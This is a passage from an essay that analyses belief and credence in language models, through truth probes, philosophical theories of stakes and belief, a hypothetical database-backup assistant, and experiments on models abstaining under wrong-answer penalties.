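Burns and colleagues had often reported accuracy above 80 percent, but only 62.1 percent on the one model they tested that has the same basic design as today's chatbots. On LLaMA 30b, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were 50 to 57 percent accurate, where 50 is the lowest score the method can get. The probes still met the consistency requirement very well, so they were tracking something consistent other than truth.

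The formula also shows why we shouldn't read a probe's output as the model's credence. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.16, so training pushes it towards 0.99 and 0.01 however unsure the model is. Probes trained on labels have a related problem, because training rewards them for being right, not for matching the model's confidence. Dies and colleagues, whose measure of stability relies on probes, therefore treat the probes' probabilities as estimates of how much support a statement has in the network, not as direct observations of a credence.

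This affects how to interpret comparisons between probes and what models say. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found that probes on three models were much better calibrated than the models' own forecasts. Sobotka and colleagues likewise found that probes estimated hidden facts about a game more accurately than the models' stated beliefs did. The models may have had better beliefs than they reported, or they may have had useful information that only the probes combined into a good estimate.

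### Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions

After these failures, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for a belief-like representation. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

The accuracy condition requires the representation to be mostly right where the model ought to be right. This has been compared to working out what speakers of an unknown language believe, which starts with whether it is raining or whether there is a chair in the room, not with monetary policy. The condition applies to the representation as a whole, so the assistant could still have a false belief about one backup. The condition's weakness is that it has to be tested on uncontroversial statements. Among these, the true statements are also the ones that scientists accept and that are easy to verify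 online, so a probe that detects either of those properties would score as well as one that detects truth.

The coherence condition requires that the representation respect logic and probability and stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. A method that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work for the two joined by "and". The probes modelled on Azaria and Mitchell's met the accuracy condition on the original statements but failed the coherence condition when those statements were negated. The label-free probes met the coherence condition, at least for negation, but failed the accuracy condition.

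Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the representation work for every subject. Otherwise researchers couldn't use it on questions whose answers they don't know. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found in *The Geometry of Truth* that the direction separating true statements from false ones could differ even between statements that a city is in a country and statements that it isn't. Friedman and Duede describe later work by Bürger and colleagues, who found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. That would explain the trouble with negation, since a probe trained only on affirmative sentences cannot separate the two directions.

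Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic condition. A model that stored its opinions about cities and about plants in unrelated ways might still track the truth, but researchers would struggle to find out what it believed.

The last condition is use. The model must draw on the representation, as one draws on a belief, in working out what to write.

### Decoding and use

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Suppose the assistant has just read the server's log. Its activations will then contain a lot of information from the log, and a probe could probably learn to read from them whether the backup is complete. The probe could do this even if the assistant refused every request to delete a database, whatever the log said, in which case the information would play no part in the refusal.

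Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and checking whether the model's output changes. Marks and Tegmark had a model judge whether statements were true or false, then altered its activations along their truth direction. If shifting the activations for "Paris is in France" towards the false end makes the model more likely to answer "false", the direction affects its answers.

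However, that experiment changes only what the model says about truth. A belief should also affect what the model does with it. In an example that Herrmann and Levinstein made up, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If a researcher pushed its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommended the newspaper, the representation would be doing more of the work of a belief. They admit that such tests are hard to design, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would behave quite differently. (When Sobotka and colleagues shifted a model's estimate of its opponent, its play usually moved as expected, though only modestly.)

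Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer, and on single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In large models, the probes separated true statements from false ones well. Steering the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, and training on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across topics. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads.

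Coherence was the weakest result, and they describe it as moderate. Dies and colleagues tested exact rules using different probes and also found that the probabilities rarely satisfied them. This matters for the backup case, where an evaluator may want to know whether a modest drop in a reading means the model has become less sure. If merely rewording the sentence also moves the reading, a drop of that size is weak evidence that the model's confidence has changed.

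### Paris and New York

Another approach defines beliefs by their role in guiding the model's answer, whether or not they are true. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) defines a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges inside the model in response to the prompt. In one example, the researchers told a model that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then asked it for the capital of France. The representations of Paris and New York are competing beliefs, and the final answer is the action. The researchers were testing for one proposed indicator of consciousness, but they don't claim to have shown that models are conscious.

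To measure each one, they copied the model's internal state at many points in its reasoning. They inserted each copy into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the text that followed mentioned Paris or New York. The dominance of Paris is the share of these states from which the model produced the word "Paris". They then took

*difference = dominance of Paris − dominance of New York*

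The median difference on factual questions was 0.45 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.61 for Llama 3.3 70B when the prompt contained no false claim. It fell to −0.35 for Gemma and 0.21 for Llama when the prompt asserted a false answer. Mentioning the wrong answer in a harmless sentence ("New York is a city") had a much smaller effect, so the models were responding to the claim and not only to the word.

The researchers also took an internal state that contained the answer the model had not chosen and added it back at intervals while the model reasoned, stopping before the final answer. This shifted the model's relative preference toward that answer in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases, depending on the model and task, where chance is 50 percent. A shift counted as a success even if the model still gave its original answer, so the results show that these internal states influence the answer, but not how often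 changing them would reverse it.

The measure probably does not distinguish belief from acceptance. With a false claim in the prompt, Gemma's difference was −0.01 when it was instructed to trust its own knowledge and −0.49 when it was instructed to treat the user as absolutely authoritative. A schoolgirl whose teacher insisted on the answer "New York" would have New York in mind as she wrote it down, but she need not have changed her mind about France. The measure seems to track the answer the model is working towards, whether the model believes that answer or was told to give it.

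### Reading the network as the stakes rise

When the assistant says that the backup is complete but won't delete the original, an internal test could show whether its representation of "the backup is complete" changes as an error becomes more costly. An evaluator would keep the server log the same, raise the stated loss from $90 to $990 and beyond, and measure the representation each time. If the measurement stayed level while the assistant went from deleting to declining, she would have evidence that something other than its view of the backup had changed, perhaps how sure it needed to be before deleting. If the measurement fell, the higher stakes would have affected the representation itself.

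No published study seems to have made this measurement. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' average stated confidence barely changed as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but stated confidence is part of a model's output, not a measurement of its internal state.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions that it could decline to answer. They averaged its activations over 25 questions on which it was confident, subtracted the average over 25 on which it was not, and added the result to its activations on new questions. Boosting confidence this way made the model decline less often, and suppressing it made the model decline more often. Changing something inside a model that resembles confidence can therefore change whether it declines to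 answer.

That something may not be confidence alone. The researchers chose the 50 questions by how much the model preferred its best answer to abstaining, so the difference between the two averages could include a general readiness to answer. In another part of the study, they told models to abstain below various levels of confidence, but they measured confidence in an earlier phase, when the models could not abstain. The results therefore can't show whether confidence itself changes when the rule becomes stricter.

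Raising the stakes in the missing experiment would also change the prompt, and the evaluator would have to account for that. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes that detect high-stakes conversations from Llama 3.3 70B's activations. If a model's activations carry that information, a warning about losing a database could shift a truth probe's output without changing what the model believes about the backup. As a check, the evaluator could also apply the truth probe to "Paris is in France" in the same conversation. If the probe's output fell for the statement about the backup but not for the one about Paris, the evaluator could be more confident that the change concerned the backup.

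## Does declining to act at high stakes show that the belief is missing?

The harm an error would do can change what the assistant should do, even if its credence that the backup is complete stays the same. Suppose that credence is 0.98. If the assistant deletes the original and the backup is complete, it gains 1. If the backup is incomplete, it loses 10 when the database holds only test data and 100 when it holds customer records. If it declines to delete the original, it gains and loses nothing.

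As before, deleting is worthwhile only if the credence is above *l* / (*g* + *l*), where *g* is the gain and *l* the loss. The threshold is 10/11, or 0.909, for the test data and 100/101, or 0.990, for the customer records. The assistant's credence lies between the two, so its expected payoff from deleting changes sign:

loss of 10: 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78

loss of 100: 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02

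The assistant should delete the test data and keep the customer records. Its choice should switch at a loss of 49, where the expected payoff of deleting is zero. So its refusal to delete the customer records doesn't show that it has become less confident in the backup. The refusal doesn't show high confidence either, because an assistant with a credence of 0.5 would also decline.

An agent with a credence of 0.98 that the backup is complete is not certain that it is. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent believes it outright, and on one theory of belief the answer depends on how much could be lost.

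### How the behavioural definition goes wrong

Sahbane and colleagues use a behavioural definition that compares what an agent does with what it would do if it had observed that a proposition was true, or that it was false. Suppose the assistant could lose 100 and can only delete or decline. It would have deleted the original if it had observed that the backup was complete, and declined if it had observed that the backup was incomplete.

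The assistant has observed neither, and it declines to delete the original. It therefore acts as it would if it had observed that the backup is incomplete, and it would have acted differently if it had observed that the backup is complete. This meets both of the definition's conditions, so the assistant counts as believing that the backup is *incomplete*, although it is 98 percent confident that the backup is complete. When it could lose only 10, it deletes the original, so by the same definition it believes the backup is complete.

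This is a more serious fault than failing to detect a belief. The assistant told the engineer that the backup was complete, and it thought this was very probably true. Concluding that it believed the opposite implies that it lied to her.

The definition would give the same wrong result for people. A homeowner would buy fire insurance if she had observed that her house was going to burn down, and wouldn't if she had observed that it wasn't. So if she buys insurance, the definition implies that she believes her house will burn down. This happens because the definition compares an uncertain agent with two imaginary agents who are both certain. When one kind of error is much worse than the other, a sensible agent guards against it, and so acts like the imaginary agent who is certain of the bad outcome.

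Adding a third option changes the result. In the original story, the assistant asked for a person to check the backup. If it had seen that the backup was incomplete, it would presumably have run the backup again, and if it had seen that the backup was complete, it would have deleted the original. It would not have asked for a check in either case, so the definition no longer attributes either belief to it. That is an improvement, but the result now depends on which options the evaluator offered. It would be better to start from the assistant's credence, which requires a theory of how credence relates to outright belief.

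### Belief as high credence

The simplest theory is the Lockean thesis, on which believing something means having a credence in it above a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.95, the assistant's credence that the backup is complete is high enough for belief, whatever it stands to lose. Its refusal to act is irrelevant to whether it has the belief, because only its credence matters.

The 0.95 threshold needs a justification, because with a threshold of 0.99 the assistant would lack the belief even when it deleted the test data. In *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*, Weatherson (2005) discusses Robert Stalnaker's objection that any such number is arbitrary, since nothing important seems to change when a credence moves from just below it to just above. The usual reply is that the boundary is vague, like the boundary of baldness. Weatherson answers that on most theories of vagueness,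 belief still begins at some number, even if it is indeterminate which number.

Another of Stalnaker's objections is about combining beliefs. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.98 that each of three independent backups is complete. Its credence that all three are complete should be 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.941. With a threshold of 0.95, it believes of each backup that it is complete, but does not believe that all three are. This seems wrong, because someone who has agreed to each claim can hardly refuse to agree that all three are true.

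Defenders of the threshold reply with the preface paradox. A historian writes a long book and believes every claim in it, but says in the preface that it must contain some mistakes. David Christensen argues that all these beliefs could be rational, though they can't all be true. Weatherson suggests that she need not fully believe each claim, and may be like a detective who sets out her best guess about a murder without qualifying every sentence.

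The historian example makes it easier to accept that someone can believe each of many claims without believing that they are all true. If the assistant looked after a hundred independent backups and had a credence of 0.98 that each was complete, it should expect about two to be incomplete, but it might still say of any one of them that it was complete. The arbitrary threshold is a bigger problem for an evaluator. It would determine whether the assistant believes the backup is complete, and she has no good reason to choose 0.95 over 0.99.

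### Belief that lapses as the stakes rise

Weatherson's own theory does not need a fixed number. He starts from the idea that to believe something is to treat it as true when deciding what to do. If a person already treats *p* as true, then asking her to assume *p* should make no difference to what she prefers. In symbols, she believes *p* if and only if, for all actions *A* and *B* and all propositions *q* that matter to her,

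*A* ≥ *B* given *q* ↔ *A* ≥ *B* given *p* and *q*

where "≥" means that she thinks the first action is at least as good as the second.

*A* and *B* must be options that she has and takes seriously. Otherwise, hardly anyone would count as believing anything. Weatherson believes that the statue in front of him won't wave back when he waves at it. A hypothetical bet wins him eternal life in paradise if random quantum effects make the statue wave, and costs him a penny if they don't. He would take the bet, but if he assumed that the statue wouldn't wave, he would turn it down. Since nobody is offering him this bet, it doesn't count against his belief.

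In the backup case, the assistant can either delete or decline. When it could lose 10, it prefers to delete, and assuming that the backup is complete wouldn't change that preference, so it believes that the backup is complete. When it could lose 100, it prefers to decline but would prefer to delete if it assumed that the backup was complete, so it no longer has the belief, even though its credence is 0.98 in both cases.

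The formula alone would then imply that the assistant believes the backup is incomplete, because assuming so would leave its preference for declining unchanged. Weatherson's full theory avoids this mistake. He noticed a similar problem with questions that have no practical bearing, such as whether Julius Caesar had breakfast on the day he crossed the Rubicon. Neither answer affects any decision Weatherson has to make, so the formula implies that he believes both. He therefore adds conditions that require a credence above 0.5 for belief. The assistant's credence that the backup is incomplete is only 0.02, so at a possible loss of 100 it has no belief either way.

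Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, object that a rational agent doesn't gain or lose a belief merely because her preferences change, unless the change is evidence about the matter. Their example is Stella, who is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam. She turns down a bet in which she wins a penny if she is right and dies if she is wrong. On Weatherson's theory, the offer makes her stop believing that steel is stronger.

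The objection applies even when the possible loss stays the same. Suppose the assistant could still lose 10, but storage has become so cheap that deleting the original would gain only 0.1. The threshold is now 10/10.1, or 0.990, so it should decline. On Weatherson's theory, the fall in the price of storage would make the assistant stop believing that the backup is complete, even though the price has nothing to do with whether the backup worked.

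Ross and Schroeder also argue that Weatherson's theory does not explain why a false belief is a mistake. If the backup turns out to be incomplete, anyone who believed it was complete was wrong. But someone who had a credence of 0.98 can say she took no stand and only thought it very likely. They borrow this argument from Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, who used it against the fixed threshold.

Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, accepts the point about false beliefs and changes his theory. A believer must now be willing, in at least one possible decision, to take *p* as given, which means ignoring the possibility that it is false. She must also answer any question that currently interests her in the same way, and for the same reasons, whether or not she assumes *p*. The assistant's current question is whether to delete the original. When it could lose 100, its answer is no, but the answer would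 be yes if it assumed that the backup was complete, so on the revised theory it still lacks the belief.

Under the revised theory, not every refusal shows that the belief is missing. Suppose the assistant declines because the company forbids it to delete anything without a manager's approval. It should then decline whether or not it assumes the backup is complete, so even on Weatherson's theory, its refusal is no reason to deny that it believes the backup is complete.

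Weatherson concludes that Stella lacks the belief. He admits that this isn't the most intuitive conclusion, but he prefers it to the alternatives. He compares beliefs to maps. The street directory everyone used when he was growing up in Melbourne showed few walking trails and almost nothing about hills, so it was no good for hiking. A driver who goes hiking changes maps, and changes back when she returns to her car. Similarly, on his view, people normally stop taking a proposition for granted when the stakes rise and start again when the stakes fall, without any sense of having changed their minds.

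Weatherson distinguishes this from a case in which high stakes merely cause a change of belief. Someone shocked by how much she could lose might reconsider what she had taken for granted and come to think it only probable. Similarly, high stakes could lead the assistant to reread the server log and lower its credence to 0.9. Its view of the backup would then have changed, which any theory of belief could allow for.

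### Belief that the stakes override

Ross and Schroeder think that beliefs persist when the stakes are high. They start from the fact that nobody can consider every possibility. In their example, Renzo has to return a DVD before the shop closes. He can take a $3 train that will get him there on time, or a $2 train that has a 50% chance of missing his stop, which would cost him a $5 fine. The $2 train would cost him $4.50 on average, so he takes the $3 one.

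Renzo has ignored the possibility that the ticket scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to buy another. If he gave this a probability of 0.0001, his expected costs would be $4.5002 and $3.0003, and he would make the same choice after a lot more arithmetic. In the shorter calculation, he treats it as true that the scanner will accept his ticket, whereas in the longer one he treats it only as very probable.

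People have to take shortcuts like Renzo's, and they can't stop to consider whether each one is safe. Ross and Schroeder therefore suggest that people have an automatic disposition to treat certain propositions as true, and that believing a proposition consists at least partly in having this disposition. People must be able to override the disposition, or it would be dangerous. Suppose a friend tells Sarah that the sandwich on the right is almond butter and the one on the left peanut butter. She will happily offer the one on the right to a guest with no allergies. But if the guest is her nephew, who could die from peanuts, she will give him a tuna sandwich instead, which she can recognise by sight.

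On this account, Sarah can still believe that the sandwich on the right is almond butter while she hands over the tuna. Similarly, the assistant can believe that the backup is complete if it normally treats this as true, even though it stops doing so when it could lose 100. Ross and Schroeder, unlike Weatherson, don't have to say that the assistant loses the belief and gets it back when the possible loss falls.

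Weatherson objects that this makes Stella incoherent. His argument carries over to the backup, where these six claims can't all be true:

1. The assistant believes that the backup is complete.
2. It believes that if the backup is complete, deleting the original will gain 1 and lose nothing.
3. If it believes both of these things and considers what deleting would do, it will believe that deleting will gain 1 and lose nothing.
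4. It would rather gain 1 and lose nothing than gain nothing.
5. If it believes that deleting will gain 1 and lose nothing, and would rather have that than nothing, it will delete.
6. It does not delete.

The second, fourth and sixth claims are given in the story. Weatherson rejects the first. He thinks the third is hard to deny, so Ross and Schroeder have to reject the fifth and accept that an agent can rationally pass up something she wants and believes she could have for free.

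Ross and Schroeder can reply that the fifth claim holds only by default. When the assistant infers that deleting will lose nothing, the high stakes also override its disposition to treat *that* conclusion as true. It then reasons from its credence of 0.98, and with an expected payoff of −1.02 it would be foolish to delete. This seems a reasonable answer. People often say things like "I believe it's safe, but I'm not going to bet my life on it", and nobody accuses them of contradicting themselves. The cost is that we can no longer predict what an agent will do from its outright beliefs and desires alone. We also need to know when the stakes override its beliefs. (Wimmer raises a different doubt. Wimmer (2021) questions whether belief requires a disposition to treat anything as true in reasoning.)

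Suppose an assistant never treats the backup as complete. Even with the test data, it reasons that there is a 98 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 2 percent chance of losing 10. It deletes the test data and keeps the customer records, just like an assistant that takes the backup for granted at low stakes. Surprisingly, on Ross and Schroeder's account it has only a high credence that the backup is complete, not an outright belief. We can't tell the two assistants apart by their actions, but we might be able to by how they reason.

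It is also uncertain how much of their case for stable beliefs applies to language models. They argue that dropping a belief when the stakes rise and forming it again when the stakes fall would waste mental effort, and they point out that such arguments depend on contingent facts about human beings. An evaluator will usually test a model at low and high stakes in separate conversations, so each running instance forms its view of the backup from its own prompt and has no earlier belief to keep or drop. The evaluator can still ask whether the instance facing a loss of 100 has the disposition, that is, whether it would have treated the backup as complete if less had been at stake.

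### Belief without acceptance

Other philosophers explain a refusal like the assistant's with a second attitude, acceptance. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that what we accept guides our actions, as well as what we believe. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another, and a person can reasonably decline to accept something she believes. The assistant could believe the whole time that the backup is complete, but accept this when it plans tonight's jobs and not when it decides whether to delete the only other copy.

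L. Jonathan Cohen drew a similar distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), where belief is a passive feeling and acceptance is an active policy. According to Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Cohen described accepting something as having or adopting a policy of using it as a premise in some or all contexts. People can't simply decide to believe something, but they can decide to accept it. Soter's example is a lawyer who believes from the evidence that her client is guilty but accepts that he is innocent while she defends him. The assistant is in the opposite position, since it believes something that it doesn't accept.

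Soter suggests that accepting something involves preventing a belief from having its usual effects on reasoning and action, much as people stop an emotion from affecting how they behave. If something like this happens in a language model, the model's internal representation of the backup might stay the same but have less influence on its decision to delete. But Ross and Schroeder would expect much the same pattern, so finding it would not show which theory is right.

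Beliefs, as Soter describes them, guide a person by default, so if the assistant believes that the backup was complete, it should act on that belief wherever it has no special reason not to. If it never relies on the backup, even when it has nothing to lose, its unwillingness to accept the proposition in one decision no longer explains its behavior well. Without this condition, a model could say that the backup was complete, refuse to rely on it for anything, and still count as believing it but not accepting it.

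Weatherson also objects that if beliefs can lapse when a person's interests change, much of what philosophers call acceptance is just belief that is highly sensitive to those interests. This might account for the assistant, which would believe at low stakes that the backup is complete but would not believe it at high stakes. It works less well for the lawyer, who still thinks in court that her client is guilty.

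Cohen's distinction is difficult to apply to a language model for two reasons. First, he treats acceptance as voluntary, but developers may have trained the assistant to ask for confirmation before any irreversible step. It would then behave as if it had a policy, but the developers would have chosen it. Second, the assistant's answer to the engineer may express what it accepts rather than what it believes. Cohen asks which of the two we should presume people's assertions express. If the answer expresses acceptance, it shows only that the assistant accepted the backup as complete for the purposes of the conversation, and the refusal shows that it did not accept this for the purposes of deleting the original. Neither would then show directly what the assistant believes.

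### Stakes and knowledge

So far the question has been whether high stakes remove a belief. Philosophers who write about stakes often ask instead whether stakes affect what a person knows or is justified in believing. The view that they do is called pragmatic encroachment, and the usual example is about a bank.

On a Friday afternoon, Hannah goes to deposit her pay cheque and finds a long queue at the bank. She was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, so she thinks it will be open tomorrow. In one version, it doesn't matter when she deposits the cheque, so she goes home. In the other, she has a large bill to pay and almost no money in her account, so she has to deposit the cheque by Saturday. Her evidence about the bank's hours is the same in both. Jason Stanley argues that she may know in the first version that the bank will be open tomorrow, but not in the second.

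Fantl and McGrath make a similar claim about justification. On their principle, a person is justified in believing *p* only if it is rational for her to prefer what she would prefer if she assumed *p*. If Hannah assumed the bank would be open on Saturday, she would prefer to go home. Because her bill is due, this preference would be irrational, so she isn't justified in believing the bank will be open.

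Neither claim implies that Hannah has lost her belief. She may stand in the queue on Friday still thinking that the bank will be open on Saturday. Similarly, high stakes might mean that the assistant doesn't know that the backup is complete, or isn't justified in believing it, but it could still believe it. If the assistant said "I don't know for certain that it's complete" before declining to delete the customer records, this would not show that its earlier answer was insincere. It might show that the answer was improper if, as many philosophers hold, one should assert only what one knows.

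The two issues are easy to confuse because a theory of belief can help explain why stakes affect knowledge. In Weatherson's example, Harry and Louise run for a train that they hope is a local, and hear another passenger say that it is. Both should be about 90 percent confident. Louise has little to lose if the passenger is wrong, but Harry would miss the start of his daughter's football match. Weatherson agrees with Fantl and McGrath that only Louise is justified in believing that the train is a local. However, he thinks the stakes affect only whether being 90 percent confident amounts to a belief, which it does in Louise's situation but not in Harry's.

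Weatherson also thinks that Fantl and McGrath's principle fails for people who are wrong about the stakes. Suppose the assistant carelessly assumes that the database holds only test data, although the evidence shows that it holds customer records. Its confidence that the backup is complete matches the evidence in the server log, so by his reasoning that belief is justified. Its preference for deleting the original is still irrational, because it rests on the careless assumption about what the database contains.

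Ross and Schroeder assume for the sake of argument that a person doesn't know *p* if it would be irrational for her to act as if *p*. On that assumption, Sarah doesn't know that the sandwich on the right is safe for her nephew. They argue that she still believes it is safe, but lacks knowledge because knowledge requires being justified in actively relying on the belief, and at that moment she isn't.

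Some philosophers deny that stakes affect knowledge. Keith DeRose holds that the word "know" has stricter standards in some conversations than in others. *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?* (2018) considers whether someone like Hannah might know that the bank will be open even though something about her situation defeats this as a reason for action. An evaluator can judge whether the assistant lied without settling that dispute, because lying depends on what the assistant believed, and it might have believed that the backup was complete whether or not it knew this.

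The table applies the tests and theories of belief to an assistant that says the backup is complete. The assistant deletes the original when it could lose 10 and declines when it could lose 100. Its credence that the backup is complete is 0.98 both times, and its only options are to delete or decline.

| Test or theory | Possible loss of 10: it deletes | Possible loss of 100: it declines |
|---|---|---|
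| Assertion test | Believes the backup is complete | Believes the backup is complete |
| Action test, on the behavioural definition | Believes the backup is complete | Believes the backup is incomplete |
| Preference test, if it values the outcomes as stated | Has a credence of at least 0.909 | Has a credence of at most 0.990 |
| Internal test | Believes it, if a suitable representation is present and in use | The same, unless the higher loss changes the representation |
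| Credence above a fixed threshold of 0.95 | Believes it | Believes it |
| Belief as unchanged preferences | Believes it | Has no belief either way |
| Belief as a disposition that stakes can override | Believes it, if it treats the backup as complete and not just as very likely to be | Still believes it, if it would treat the backup as complete at lower stakes |
| Belief separate from acceptance | Accepts it, and probably believes it | May believe it, but doesn't accept it when deciding whether to delete |

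## What do models do when the stated cost of error rises?

The imaginary assistant in the backup case keeps its credence at 0.98 and correctly stops deleting once it could lose more than 49. A real language model might ignore the size of the loss, or respond to it in some other way. Several groups of researchers have tested how models respond, mostly with quiz questions.

In a typical experiment, a model can either answer a question or abstain, and the prompt states how many points a wrong answer costs. The researchers then ask the same question with a different penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *λ* points and abstaining earns nothing, the decision threshold *l* / (*g* + *l*) becomes

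*λ* / (1 + *λ*)

As in the backup case, penalties of 10 and 100 give thresholds of 0.909 and 0.990, while a penalty of 1 gives 0.5. Suppose a model has credences of 0.6, 0.92 and 0.995 in its answers to three questions. It should answer all three when the penalty is 1, two when it is 10, and only one when it is 100.

A larger penalty is not evidence about the question, so it shouldn't change how confident the model is. As the penalty rises, a consistent agent should abstain more often, or at least no less often, and it should never answer a question that it declined at a lower penalty. Researchers can check both without knowing the model's credences. But a model that abstains equally often at every penalty isn't necessarily inconsistent. If its credence in every answer is 0.999, it should always answer, and if its credence is 0.3, it should abstain even when the penalty is only 1.

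### Telling a model when to guess

Some of these experiments follow a proposal from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), in which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare language models to students who guess on a hard exam. They argue that developers usually train and evaluate models with tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question. The prompt might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75 percent confident, because mistakes lose points.

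For the points to match a threshold *t*, the penalty must be *t* / (1 − *t*), which is 3 when *t* is 0.75. Moon notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) that the preprint gives 2 instead. With a penalty of 2, answering raises the expected score at any credence above 0.67, so a model with a credence of 0.7 would have to choose between following the instruction and earning more points.

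In a later version of the rule, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and abstaining scores *t*. This version calls for the same decisions as the earlier one, though it looks more generous. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the earlier scores of 1 for a right answer, −*t* / (1 − *t*) for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues tried the later rule on four leading models. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining, so the answers they gave must have been right less often than the threshold required.

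### Penalties up to 100

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* describes a larger test, called RiskEval, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The researchers ran it on ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (harder still). The prompt gave the scoring rule and asked for an answer and a confidence level. It didn't state a confidence threshold, so a model had to work out that a penalty of 100 calls for 99 percent confidence.

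The models answered almost every question, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. Their average stated confidence also hardly changed, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Their mistake was to keep answering even when their confidence was too low to justify risking the penalty.

The researchers measured this with policy consistency, the share of questions on which a model's decision matched what the threshold required, given its stated confidence. They also calculated how many points each model would have earned if a program had made the decisions by applying the threshold to the model's stated confidence. The table gives results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided all scores by 1 + *λ* so that the largest penalties wouldn't dominate.

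| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Score from its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.935 | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.670 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.506 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
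| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 0.761 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest policy consistency but nearly the worst score. It was often wrong while stating extremely high confidence, so its choice to answer was consistent with that confidence. Policy consistency measures how well a model's actions match its stated confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. A model that answered every question with 100% stated confidence would therefore have perfect policy consistency, however often it was wrong.

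GPT-5 nano shows a different problem. On the school maths problems, its average stated confidence was about 81 percent, but it was right more than 95 percent of the time. At penalties of 10 or more, its stated confidence was too low to justify answering nearly any of the questions. It answered anyway, so its policy consistency was 2 percent, but this was the better choice because applying the threshold would have lowered its score slightly. Here the model's decisions seem to have been a better guide to its accuracy than its stated confidence was. The researchers acknowledge that a model's true internal probability may fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does.

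The prompt's request for the model's "best answer" may have contributed to the lack of abstention, because a model could easily interpret it as an instruction to answer. In a second version, the researchers also told the model to use its confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if it wasn't confident enough. This made almost no difference, but the prompt still included the request for a best answer.

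### Letting a program apply the threshold

In RiskEval, applying the threshold from outside improved every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, but at high penalties all ten scores were still below zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining. So most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions, and it doesn't show that the models' confidence was a good guide to which questions to answer. On the school maths problems, where the models made few mistakes, applying the threshold at high penalties changed the score by at most 0.02.

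Moon tried something similar with small open models, but asked each model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "true" instead of its stated confidence. This figure has to be adjusted to serve as a probability of being right, so Moon fitted a correction using questions with known answers. When Moon fitted it on the test questions themselves and the threshold was 0.5, the program let through 46 percent of the answers, and 71 percent of those were right.

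When the correction was fitted to one set of questions and tested on another, the result depended on which set was used for fitting. A correction fitted to general trivia and applied to PopQA, a set that runs from famous subjects to obscure ones, let through 29 percent of the answers at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than always abstaining. A correction fitted to PopQA and applied to general trivia was safer but cautious. An outside threshold guarantees that a model answers no more often as the stakes rise, but the quality of its decisions depends on how accurate the confidence estimates are.

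*BAS* (2026), a conference paper from Oxford researchers, proposes testing confidence across a range of thresholds. A wrong answer given with 99 percent confidence would pass a threshold of 0.98, where a mistake loses 49 points, and every lower threshold too. A wrong answer given with 60 percent confidence would lower the score far less, because the higher thresholds would exclude it. The paper reports that two models with similar average calibration can differ greatly on this score, and that even leading models are prone to severe overconfidence.

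### One line about abstaining

Moon also tested whether a model that abstains often is following the threshold. The main part of the study covers 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training, from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Each checkpoint answered short factual questions under the later of Kalai and colleagues' rules, at different thresholds.

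For some prompts, Moon added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the checkpoints abstained on average, with and without that line.

| Stated threshold | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

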